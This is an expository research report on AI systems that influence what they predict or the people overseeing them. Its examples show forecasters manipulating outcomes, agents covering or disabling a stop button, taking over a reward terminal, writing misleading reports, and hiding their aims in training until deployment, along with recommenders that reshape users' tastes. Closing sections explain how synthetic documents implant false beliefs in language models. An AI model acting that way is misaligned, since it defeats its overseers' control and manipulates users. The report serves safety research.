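Boeken and colleagues also recommend asking for conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecast of many Covid cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while any other forecast leads it to do nothing, so cases surge. No single forecast can be right, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does, because the forecast affects cases only through the policy. In the bank example, a forecaster could give the chance of failure at each level of withdrawals.

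Conditional forecasts create a new incentive, because people test only the forecast for the option they choose. In the hospital example, the accurate forecasts are a 90% chance of death without the extra care and 20% with it. The hospital then provides the care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the program instead forecasts that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the hospital withholds it and can check only the 90% forecast. The false forecast therefore lowers the program's expected error to 0.09. Hudson explains that Othman and Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always picks the best-looking option.

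Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The outcome is equally uncertain for all of them, so the effect of that uncertainty on their scores cancels out, and no forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose one program predicts that 95% of patients would die with extra care, while another gives an honest forecast of 20%. If the hospital acts on the most hopeful forecast, it provides the care. The first program's expected error is then about 0.72 and the second's is 0.16, so the first program gets a worse score. If both programs give dishonest forecasts, either one can improve its score by switching to an honest forecast.

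The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and plays its best response to the others. In experiments in a toy environment, training on this competitive score kept programs from learning to manipulate. It also removed manipulation they had already learned, more quickly and completely than taking away the incentive directly. Competitive scoring is therefore a promising alternative to making forecasters treat their forecasts as having no effect, at least where the forecasters are about equally capable. It lets them model their influence accurately, because that influence doesn't raise their scores.

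### How Scientist AI treats its own predictions

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the original version, discusses how performative prediction could bring back goal-directed behaviour. A system rewarded for long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable. If several forecasts would each come true if published, even a system that only makes predictions would in effect choose the outcome.

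Later work lets the system model its own influence but restricts how developers train the system. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the aim as separating understanding from preferences about how the world unfolds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), turns this aim into a requirement called *consequence-invariant* training. Developers train a component called the Predictor on a fixed dataset, and they may not reward or select versions of it for what their predictions cause after release. They may not even choose between saved versions by their accuracy in use. This rules out the outer loops that revealed incentives to short-sighted learners. Developers can record the effects of published predictions and add them to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations to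 explain.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem by describing a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. The training restriction is meant to ensure that the Predictor never gains from doing anything similar. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own predictions when asked about them.

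This design therefore doesn't need to assume that forecasts have no influence. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, like setting a recommender's posts to a chosen value. In the bank example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of failure for each forecast *p* that the system might publish, which gives 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Separate code, called the *scaffold*, would find that 0.5 is self-consistent. If several forecasts were self-consistent, the scaffold would choose among them using explicit rules that people can audit. If none were, it could choose the one closest to being self-consistent.

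The scaffold also checks whether publishing is dangerous. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event if the system releases its answer and if it releases nothing. In the bank example, the probability of failure is 0.5 with the forecast and 0.3 without it, so publishing multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.3. If the designers had listed the bank's failure as a harm and this ratio exceeded their limit, the system would withhold the forecast. Somebody has to decide which harms to list and where to set the limit.

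In the hospital example, the outcome depends heavily on the scaffold's rules. If "closest" means the smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting chance of death, the scaffold would choose 70%. That forecast misses by 20 points, while any higher forecast triggers the extra care and misses by at least 50. The patients would go without the extra care, and 90% of them would die. The check for harm would not detect this if patients without a forecast also receive ordinary care, because their chance of death is 90% too. The designers would have to add a rule that favors forecasts that save lives.

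Training without rewards for consequences might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues address this with a bound:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

They group possible Predictors by how well each fits the training objective and define *R*_shell as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that training does not directly favor dangerous Predictors.

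Nobody has measured either quantity for a working system, so the bound is only as convincing as the arguments for its two terms. Bengio and colleagues specify what the system that prepares the training data must do but do not supply a finished method. Their guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate predictions. It also covers only one Predictor at a time, so it would not settle what happens when several publish forecasts about the same bank and each must predict how depositors will respond to the others' forecasts.

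## Planners that ignore their influence on a stop button or an overseer

A forecaster influences people only through what it publishes, but an agent that acts in the world, such as a program running a factory, can also interfere with the people who supervise it. If they intend to switch it off and this would lower its score, it can gain by blocking the switch or misleading them. Two proposals from 2021 address this by having the agent choose its actions in an edited causal model. The model in Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* leaves out the effect of the stop button, and the one in Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi's *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* leaves out the agent's influence on anyone else's decisions.

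### Learning one world and planning in another

Holtman uses two diagrams to describe an agent. One shows the *learning world*, the environment in which the agent acts and records what happens. Each record contains a state, the agent's action and the next state. From these records, a learning system builds a function *L* that predicts how the environment responds to actions. In a factory, *L* might predict how many paperclips a machine will make and how the staff will react to a change in their shifts.

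The *planning world* is a second model, which the agent rebuilds at every step. It starts from the present state, uses *L* to predict the results of each action, and scores those results with a reward function. The agent finds the best action in this model and performs it in the real world.

A *factual planner* uses a planning world that projects the real future as well as *L* allows, while a *counterfactual planner* uses one that its designer has deliberately made inaccurate. The designer introduces the inaccuracy through the choice of nodes and arrows in the planning world. The learning system supplies only *L*, which can still be as accurate as the data allow.

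### What the planning model leaves out

In the real world, the stop-button agent has an operating mode *m*, which is "go" until someone presses the button and "stop" from then on. Its policy is

$$\pi(o, s, m) = \begin{cases} \pi^*_p(s) & \text{if } m = \text{go} \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m = \text{stop} \end{cases}$$

where *o* is the record of past observations, *s* is the present state and π\*_p is the best policy in the planning world. The planning world has no operating mode. It contains the button, and people there may press it, but the agent carries on as before.

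Suppose the agent has ten days and can make ten paperclips a day. The manager will press the stop button at the end of the second day unless the agent spends the first day welding a cover over it.

| Plan | Paperclips predicted by an accurate planning model | Paperclips predicted by the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20 | 100 |
| Cover the button | 90 | 90 |

A factual planner covers the button, but the counterfactual planner leaves it alone because, in the world it assumes when planning, covering the button only wastes a day. It also has no direct incentive to cause a stop, because pressing the button would gain it nothing. The manager presses the button on the second day, and the counterfactual planner stops with 20 paperclips after planning for 100.

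The counterfactual planner can know about the button in detail, including when the manager is likely to press it, because none of this affects its score. If the button were instead kept secret from a factual planner, that planner would have a reason to disable the button if it discovered it.

Being stopped doesn't show that *L* is wrong, either. *L* predicts how the factory responds to the agent's actions, and a stopped agent does nothing, so *L* would predict that no paperclips appear. Holtman acknowledges that a second learning system could use the records to predict the agent's behaviour, including its stops, but his designs never use such predictions to build a planning world.

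Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which is the only one that maximises paperclips, from the agent in the real world, which carries out the actions that the planning produces until its mode changes to "stop". According to Holtman, anyone who argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button prevents it from making paperclips, and so remove it, is confusing the two.

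### Indirect reasons to block the button

Holtman says that the edit removes the agent's direct incentive to control the button but can leave indirect ones. The people in the planning world are models of real people, and *L* predicts how they behave. Suppose the agent could make more paperclips by threatening the staff until they helped. The button wouldn't stop the agent in its planning world, but staff who could reach it would still be less likely to give in to threats, so the agent would have an incentive to block their access.

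If the staff would always reach the button first, the plan would fail, so the agent has no reason to try it. Otherwise, the design relies on an additional safeguard, which stops the agent when the total reward it expects exceeds a set limit. This might stop the agent before it takes the first step of a plan that was almost certain to coerce everyone, but a plan with a smaller expected reward might stay under the limit, and the agent would then be unsafe. Another safeguard stops the agent after a fixed time, in case nobody can press the button.

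The agent could also damage the button for reasons unrelated to stopping, such as using its metal for paperclips. Holtman suggests placing such equipment far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. Errors in *L* could also give the agent a reason to protect the button, for instance if *L* wrongly predicted that pressing it would wreck the machines. The agent might also build a second agent to help it. This helper would probably have no stop button, because a stop button does nothing for paperclip production in the planning world. Stopping the first agent would then leave the helper running. Holtman describes this problem as unsolved.

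He therefore calls this *suppressing* an incentive. Deleting the button's effect closes one path from the button to the reward, but others can remain. Designers can make these less dangerous but cannot prove that the risk is zero, so he recommends combining several safeguards.

### Letting people correct the agent's goal

Holtman uses the same method for an agent whose owners can replace its reward function through an input terminal. For example, an agent rewarded for the number of smiling people might start giving people drugs that make them smile. Its owners could then enter a new function that doesn't count anyone on those drugs.

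A factual planner has an incentive to enter its own reward function. In Holtman's example, the agent can either make 10 paperclips now or use the input terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step whatever happens. That reward is so large that the agent would fight people for control of the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning.

The counterfactual planner scores all future steps with the current reward function. If it entered a new function itself, it would make 10 fewer paperclips and gain nothing later, so it makes the paperclips. When the owners enter a new function, the agent uses it in its next planning world and pursues the new goal from then on.

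As a side effect of this edit, the people in the planning world have a terminal that doesn't work. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, such people ended up physically attacking the agent. A real agent could therefore prepare for an attack that real people, whose terminal works, have less reason to make. Designers could try to discourage the agent from fighting by giving the people in its planning world better weapons, but Holtman warns that this might make the agent with the terminal more dangerous.

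*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats shutdown as a change to an agent's goal in which the new goal is to shut down immediately. The method relies on predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent such changes without losing any reward. In the factory, those predictions would be 100 paperclips for leaving the button alone and 90 for covering it, the same as in the edited planning world.

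### Earlier work on indifference

Both 2021 proposals have precedents in *indifference methods*, which aim to make an agent neither seek nor avoid some event. Stuart Armstrong's version adds a balancing term to the reward to make up for what the agent loses when people stop it or change its goal. In the factory, a stop on the second day reduces output by 80 paperclips, so a bonus worth 80 would cancel the loss. With a bonus of 60, the agent would get 80 by leaving the button alone and 90 by covering it, so it would cover the button. With a bonus of 100, it would get 120 if stopped and 100 if not, so it would try to get the manager to press the button. Holtman had used balancing terms himself, and says that one of his earlier agents behaves exactly like the agent with the input terminal. He prefers editing the planning world because it makes the reason for the behaviour easier to see.

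Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's that is closer to LCDT. The agent maximises its score but ignores any effect that its action has through a chosen variable. In her example, the variable is whether someone presses the shutdown button:

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Score, counting it as not pressed | Score, counting it as pressed |
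|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and it would then have scored more by shutting down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would have scored more by making paperclips. The only solution is to choose each of these two actions with probability one half. The agent never destroys the button, but half the time it shuts down without being asked. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes treating the variable as independent of the action instead, which requires a prior probability for each action, as LCDT also does.

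A commenter on Taylor's post wanted an agent that would respond to signs of a coming shutdown to limit the damage, without trying to influence the button. The counterfactual planner doesn't respond to such signs. Even if it could predict that the manager would press the button tomorrow, it might start a chemical process today that is dangerous to leave half-finished, because it plans as if it will still be running to finish it.

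### An agent that plans as if nobody responds to it

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal consequences. Under LCDT, short for "lonely" causal decision theory, the agent first removes some of those consequences from its causal model. It finds every path from its own decision to another agent's decision and cuts the last arrow in each. It counts both people and its own future self as other agents.

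Suppose an AI system writes a report for an overseer, who decides whether to keep it running. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the system's decision to the report, from the report to the overseer's decision, and from the overseer's decision to the system's score. The system's decision also affects the score directly, because writing takes effort. LCDT cuts the arrow from the report to the overseer's decision. The system can still predict that its choice changes the report, but it treats the overseer's decision as unaffected by the report.

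LCDT still calculates a probability for the overseer's decision, using a fixed prior over the system's own choice. In this invented example, the overseer keeps the system running 40% of the time after an honest report and 90% of the time after a misleading one. If the prior gives an 80% chance of an honest report, the overall probability that the overseer keeps the system running is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. The system gains 10 points if it stays in operation and loses 1 point for the extra effort of a misleading report.

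| Report | Expected score under causal decision theory | Expected score under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 5 |
| Misleading | 8 | 4 |

The LCDT system writes the honest report because that takes less work. If the misleading report took less work, the system would write that one instead, but it would not try to make it convincing.

Hubinger and Shimi had no exact definition of deception to build into an agent, so they looked for a broader restriction that would rule it out. Deceiving someone is useful when it changes what they decide, and an agent using LCDT doesn't count such changes when it evaluates its actions.

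In one test problem, an agent goes through a series of steps, some in training with an overseer and some in deployment without one, and cannot tell which kind it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the run, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and leads to the next step. With one training step followed by one deployment step, an agent that always defects earns 1 point. An agent that defects five-eighths of the time earns about 1.56 on average, so an agent that plans ahead has an incentive to sometimes hide its aims in training.

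Under LCDT, the agent sees its choice in training as making no difference, because the effect passes through the overseer's decision. It counts only the 4 points in deployment, so it always defects. Hubinger and Shimi want this result because it exposes the bad behaviour in training, where developers can correct it.

### When the task depends on how people respond

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because its planning model predicts that asking won't affect what the person does. If a person rates its answers, the model gives every answer the same expected rating. Holtman pointed out in the discussion that an LCDT agent whose reward comes directly from a person would ignore the reward.

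Hubinger and Shimi accept this loss and propose using LCDT for simulation. Their main example is HCH, an imagined person who can consult simulated copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. The agent scores well if its answer matches the one HCH would give. Its answer doesn't need to influence HCH, so the task doesn't depend on the causal links that LCDT cuts. The answers are only as trustworthy as HCH, and Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would never be deceptive.

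A critic objected that a good simulation of people may have to contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT agent would then ignore the effects of adjusting those parts, so it could not sensibly improve its simulation. A respondent conceded that this was a real concern. The agent would have to simulate people without creating any agents, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently.

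An LCDT agent would also accept any harm to people, however serious, in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere, if the harm passes through their decisions. It might even delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes that this won't affect its future decisions. The defence was again that developers would see this in training and could correct it. That is a reasonable answer for an agent that deletes itself in a test, but developers would still have to find a goal under which the agent consistently behaves well, and LCDT doesn't supply one.

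Another objection is that an LCDT agent can still gain by changing what a person's decision does. Suppose someone is about to press button A or button B, and the agent swaps the buttons' wires. LCDT makes the agent ignore its influence on the person's choice, but not its influence on the wiring. Proponents of LCDT replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, and the critic answered that it would have no reason to reveal it either.

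LCDT depends on the model correctly labelling agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT leaves the causal arrows to those parts in place, and the system can still deceive the person. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge this problem but hope that learned models will contain a general concept of an agent, perhaps copied from people, who tend to see agents everywhere.

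### What each agent knows

Both designs let the agent learn an accurate model. Hubinger and Shimi remove causal arrows only when the agent chooses an action, so it can keep learning how people really respond to it. The designs differ in how much of this knowledge the agent can use when it plans.

LCDT's planning model can depart far from reality, as an example from the discussion shows. Suppose the agent can burn a person's kite, and its prior gives a 10% chance that it will. When it evaluates burning the kite, it must still assign a 90% chance to the person being able to fly it. Holtman imagined the person in the model making the right gestures while holding a string attached to nothing. The calculation would still produce a score, but the score might not be sensible. Hubinger was willing to accept the inconsistency because it arises only when the agent makes a decision, not when it learns.

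Holtman's stop-button agent has a more coherent planning model than an LCDT agent, because the edit changes only the program running inside the agent. Its model still predicts how people will respond to requests, threats and lies, so it could ask a colleague to open a door, or lie to that colleague if lying produced more paperclips. An LCDT agent would expect no benefit from asking or lying.

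## What happens when a system with a wrong causal model keeps learning

Holtman's planner and the LCDT agent can each keep an accurate learned model separate from the edited model they plan with. A simpler recommender might use one causal model both to choose posts and to learn from clicks. If its designers build into that model the assumption that the recommender doesn't influence users, the clicks it records can count as evidence against that assumption.

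In the cats and pandas example, users who click on one panda go on to click on every later one. A recommender that ignores this change in taste shows cats. But if it sometimes shows pandas, by mistake or as an experiment, it collects evidence that its recommendations change users' tastes.

### How a small doubt grows

Suppose the designers do not rule influence out completely, but give it a prior probability of 1%. The odds against it are then 99 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two explanations gave it. The first panda click has a 40% chance under both explanations, so it changes nothing. Every later click is certain if influence is real and has a 40% chance if it isn't, so it favours influence by 1/0.4, or 2.5 to 1. After *k* later clicks, the odds in favour of influence are

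$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2.5^k.$$

| Later clicks seen | Probability that influence is real | Clicks expected from showing the next user five pandas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 28% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.99 |

Showing five cats yields 0.97 expected clicks, so the recommender switches to pandas once it puts the probability that it influences users above about 23%. One user who clicks on five pandas in a row is enough to pass that threshold, because the four clicks after the first are evidence of influence. The assumption of no influence therefore stops protecting users while the recommender still treats it as probably true.

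A lower prior only delays the discovery. With a prior of one in a million, the probability of influence reaches 50% after about fifteen later clicks. Weaker influence also delays it. If a first click raised the chance of later clicks only from 40% to 44%, the recommender would need roughly 2,800 later posts to move the probability of influence from 1% to 99%, which is still very little data for a large service. Only a prior of exactly zero prevents the discovery, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

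### When the model has no room for influence

A recommender with a prior of zero still has to explain the clicks somehow. Suppose that 5% of users are born panda fans who always click on pandas, and that the recommender knows this. A user has just clicked on five pandas out of five. If influence is impossible, an ordinary user does this with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the chance that this user is a born fan is

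$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.4^5} \approx 84\%.$$

In reality, an ordinary user who clicks on the first panda clicks on all the others, so the probability of five clicks is 0.4. The true chance that this user is a born fan is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.4} \approx 12\%.$$

The recommender estimates that this user has a 90% chance of clicking on another panda and a 50% chance of clicking on a cat, so it shows another panda. It does the same for everyone with this record, and it has changed the tastes of 88% of them. The design was meant to prevent a recommender from exploiting changes it had caused, but this one exploits them because it treats them as tastes that people always had.

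The problem gets worse if the recommender can also revise its estimate of how many users are fans. Of 1,000 users shown five pandas, 570 leave at the first one and 430 click on all five. The model with 5% fans predicted that only about 60 would click on all five. But the recommender can fit the records exactly by assuming that 43% of users are born fans and that nobody else ever clicks on a panda. It then correctly predicts an average of 0.43 × 5 = 2.15 clicks from five pandas, and shows pandas to every new user. Its model still has no arrow from posts to tastes, but it makes the same choice as a recommender designed to convert users into fans.

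More records of this kind would not expose the error, because both explanations predict them equally well. An experiment could expose it if the service automatically opened the first panda post for some randomly chosen users, and seeing the post this way had the same effect as clicking on it. If influence is real, all of these users would click on the next panda post, while the wrong model predicts that 43% would. A recommender that assigns zero probability to influence would calculate that the experiment provides no information, so its designers would have to run it.

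### Settling on the least wrong explanation

In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk studied what happens to Bayesian learning when none of the explanations under consideration is true. As data accumulate, the learner becomes increasingly confident in whichever explanation is closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$K(\theta) = \sum_y Q^*(y) \ln \frac{Q^*(y)}{Q_\theta(y)},$$

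where *Q*\*(*y*) is the true probability of outcome *y* and *Q*_θ(*y*) is the probability under explanation θ. The divergence is zero only if the two agree on every outcome. For example, if the panda recommender has to keep ordinary users' click rate at 40% and can adjust only the share of fans, the divergence is smallest at about 42% fans. The recommender would become more and more certain of this figure, although the true share is 5%.

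When a system acts, its data also depend on what it does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for this case, in which the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest available to the truth given the data that this action produces. They prove that if such learners' behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

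The news recommender from the start of this report can have two such equilibria. Calm readers click five times a week on measured articles and three times on inflammatory ones, while agitated readers click six and nine times. Suppose the recommender is given these figures, but its causal model leaves out any effect of articles on readers' moods. It uses its records to estimate *f*, the share of readers who are agitated, and predicts 5 + *f* clicks from measured articles and 3 + 6*f* from inflammatory ones. It therefore chooses inflammatory articles whenever *f* is above 0.4.

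A system that assumes its articles don't influence readers can keep them calm or keep them agitated, depending on their mood at the start. If most readers start calm, the system shows measured articles, which keep them calm, and it correctly predicts five clicks. If more than 40% start agitated, it shows inflammatory articles, which agitate everyone. Once its estimate catches up with this change, it correctly predicts nine clicks.

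Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2022), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show more generally that starting beliefs can determine where learning ends up. Each equilibrium that meets their strict stability condition is almost certain to be the long-run outcome for some initial beliefs.

In both equilibria, the recommender predicts clicks correctly only for the articles it shows. When it shows only measured articles, it predicts that inflammatory ones would get three clicks, but they would get nine. Schumacher and Thysen (2022), in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, find the same pattern in a model of employment. A marketer knows that cold calls inform customers but overlooks the damage they do to the firm's reputation. She predicts sales correctly while she keeps making the calls, but overestimates how far sales would fall if she stopped. In many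 such cases, nothing in her own experience would reveal the mistake.

### Wrong graphs that make accurate forecasts

Some wrong causal graphs also give correct forecasts on average when the system varies its actions. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler models an agent that takes a causal graph, estimates from long-run data how each variable depends on its supposed causes, and combines these estimates into forecasts. He shows that the forecasts are correct on average for every possible set of data if and only if the graph is *perfect*, meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable are directly linked.

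The news recommender's graph is inaccurate because the no-influence assumption removes the link between articles and moods, which both affect clicks. Suppose half the articles are inflammatory, so half the readers are agitated. The recommender predicts 6 clicks from inflammatory articles and 5.5 from measured ones, for an average of 5.75. The actual numbers are 9 and 5, for an average of 7. Anyone who compared the predictions with the actual totals would see that the predictions were too low on average.

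A designer could remove this warning sign without making the model more accurate. Suppose the graph has an arrow from mood to articles, as if the service picked inflammatory articles for people who were already agitated. The graph is now perfect, and its forecasts match the data on average. Spiegler points out that perfect graphs are the only ones in which passive observation cannot settle the direction of any arrow. The logs would look the same whether the articles agitated readers or the service sent them to readers who were already agitated. Choosing articles at random would settle the direction, because mood could not then affect the choice.

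Leaving mood out of the graph does not hide the incentive either. A recommender with only an arrow from articles to clicks learns that inflammatory articles earn nine clicks and measured ones earn five. Those totals include the full effect of changing users' opinions or moods, even though the graph represents neither.

Other people can also exploit systematic errors. In Spiegler's main example, businesses and households forecast inflation with a model in which the central bank's actions don't affect economic output, and which leaves out the effect of their own forecasts. In one version of the example, the bank can keep inflation above what they expect on average, which raises output. Someone who knew which causal link a recommender's model lacked might be able to exploit its errors too.

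### Why an error can survive comparison with better models

A system could also keep its current model until another one explains the data much better. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that switches when the data are more than a fixed number of times as likely under the rival model as under its current one. If that number is 1,000, the panda recommender that assumes a 40% click rate for everyone would switch to the influence model after eight later clicks, because each click multiplies this ratio by 2.5 and 2.5⁸ is about 1,526. But a recommender that has settled on 43% born fans would never switch, because its model explains the data as well as the true one does and the ratio stays at 1.

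Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival if and only if an agent using only that model has some chance of settling into a *self-confirming equilibrium*, where its beliefs exactly match the results of the actions it takes. The agent must also start out fairly sure of the right parameter values within the wrong model, or some rival would eventually replace the model.

One of Ba's applications explains why extreme pessimism about the stock market lasts longer than extreme optimism. Pessimists stay out of the market and never see what they would have earned, while optimists trade and learn from the results. A recommender that predicts pandas will be unpopular is in the pessimists' position. As long as it shows only cats, it gets no evidence about pandas, and the no-influence assumption works as its designers intended. The protection is therefore most secure in a system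 that never experiments, but recommenders usually have to experiment to find out what people like.

The system may also fail to record the evidence that its model is wrong. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies people who overlook information that their mistaken model makes seem irrelevant. If a recommender assumes that every panda post has the same chance of a click, it needs only the total numbers of posts and clicks. It could discard the order of the posts, which would have shown that everyone who clicked on the first panda post kept clicking on later ones.

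Competition can also let errors persist. Fudenberg and Lanzani (*Which misspecifications persist?*, 2023) show that a model that fits the data better can fail to spread through a population if it leads to actions with lower payoffs. But when a company selects recommenders by clicks, competition usually works against the no-influence assumption, because a recommender that models its influence on users gets more clicks.

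### Revising a causal model after a surprise

A system can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after an event to which it gave zero probability. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives the agent fallback beliefs for such events. In the paper's example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes, but they breed them for the money, and many escape. The rise in the number of cobras is impossible under his model, so he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

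In their other main example, a tribe prays before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as both the tribe's model and the true one predict. Skipping the prayer once would reveal the mistake, but the tribe sees no reason to risk it. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces evidence that leaves those beliefs unchanged.

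Unlike the governor, the panda recommender would never observe something its model rules out. If each click has a 40% chance, ten clicks in a row still have a probability of about one in 10,000, so fallback beliefs of this kind would never come into use. A system that makes probabilistic predictions therefore needs something like Ba's threshold to reject its model.

Halpern and colleagues also show that learning from random outcomes may never settle. Suppose an agent is choosing between two buttons and considers two explanations of how they work. In the first, the right button pays out 75% of the time and the left 50%. In the second, these rates are reversed. Both buttons actually pay out 50% of the time. If the agent keeps pressing the right button, the results fit the second explanation better, so it switches to the left. The results there fit the first explanation better, so it switches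 back, and the cycle repeats forever. A recommender in a similar position might pass an audit one month and behave differently the next, even if its users and training method stayed the same.

### Whether capable agents must learn the truth

A capable enough system might eventually find an accurate model anyway. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for an agent that must choose well after many different changes to its environment, such as fixing or shifting the value of a variable. The agent's *regret* is the expected score it loses compared with the best possible policy. If it has no regret under any mixture of these changes, its choices are almost always enough to reconstruct the causal graph, with its probabilities, for every variable that affects the score. If it has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate and can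 miss weak links, which might include the slow effect of a news feed on opinions.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its score through the environment. This excludes the case that matters most here, where posts affect what users click by changing their opinions. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

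Even with that extension, the 2024 result covers only variables that affect the score. If a recommender is scored only on users' original opinions, their changed opinions don't affect its score, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to learn how it changes them. If a recommender is scored on real clicks but plans with a no-influence model, changed opinions do affect its score, but it earns 0.97 clicks where 2.0 are available, so it doesn't have the low regret the theorem requires. The theorem shows that a recommender must contain information about its influence to perform almost perfectly on real clicks under all these changes, but not that a recommender built to perform worse will learn why it does.

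Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

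$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if *P* is 0.4 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 50 subgoals, the estimate is within about 0.10 of the truth. With up to 1,000 subgoals, it is within about 0.02. In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. Because it is competent, its choices show which goal is more achievable, and enough of them narrow down the probability.

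This theorem could apply to a causal link that one score leaves out. Suppose the same system recommends posts and teaches people, and its recommender score leaves out changes in opinion. To teach well over many steps, it would need to know how text changes what people think, and its policy as a whole would encode this knowledge. The proof requires competence on only a small set of goals, but those goals have to depend on the link. It gives no reason to expect the system to know about a link that doesn't affect anything it can do well.

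The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change over time, that the agent observes it fully, and that every state is reachable from every other. Readers' opinions are partly hidden, and in the panda example people who come to like pandas never go back, so their earlier states are no longer reachable. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims in its title that the result holds without full observation.

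Myopic agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities. A myopic recommender could therefore perform very well without having learned how it changes people.

Richens and colleagues show only that the policy encodes a model. They say this doesn't establish whether the agent plans with that model or what the agent knows. A system could encode its influence on people and still plan as if it had none, as Holtman's planner does with its stop button.

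The researchers also describe a variant for agents that act almost optimally according to their own model, true or not. In that case, the same procedure recovers the agent's model, so an auditor could check whether the no-influence assumption remained after months of learning. So far, they have tested the basic procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

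## False beliefs trained into language models

The designs described so far change an identifiable part of the system or its training, such as an arrow in a causal graph, a term in a score or the examples a predictor learns from. A language model, which is a program trained to predict text, has no causal graph to edit. Its knowledge of how words influence people is somewhere in billions of numerical weights. Its training text also repeatedly contradicts the no-influence assumption, in marketing textbooks, accounts of bank runs and news stories about recommenders. Designers can still change the score used to train the model, as MONA does, but to make the model reason as if its answers influenced nobody, they would have to give it a false belief.

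One approach, *mechanistic editing*, tries to find where a model's weights store an association and edit them directly, for example to link cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that a leading version of this method often implanted one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief. The method works best on short links between two concepts, but influence on users has consequences in almost every subject. Putting the false claim into new training text has been more successful.

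### Writing documents that take a false fact for granted

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) first describe in detail a world in which a false claim is true. In one example about baking, people in that world preheat the oven to 450°F and use frozen butter. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention each key fact, writes many documents of each kind and revises them. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the target model, which means they continue its training on this smaller set of text. The documents resemble ordinary web pages and textbooks and don't instruct the model to say anything to users.

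For each fact, Slocum and colleagues usually used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), which cost about $80 to generate. They added an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these steps, the model kept mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations.

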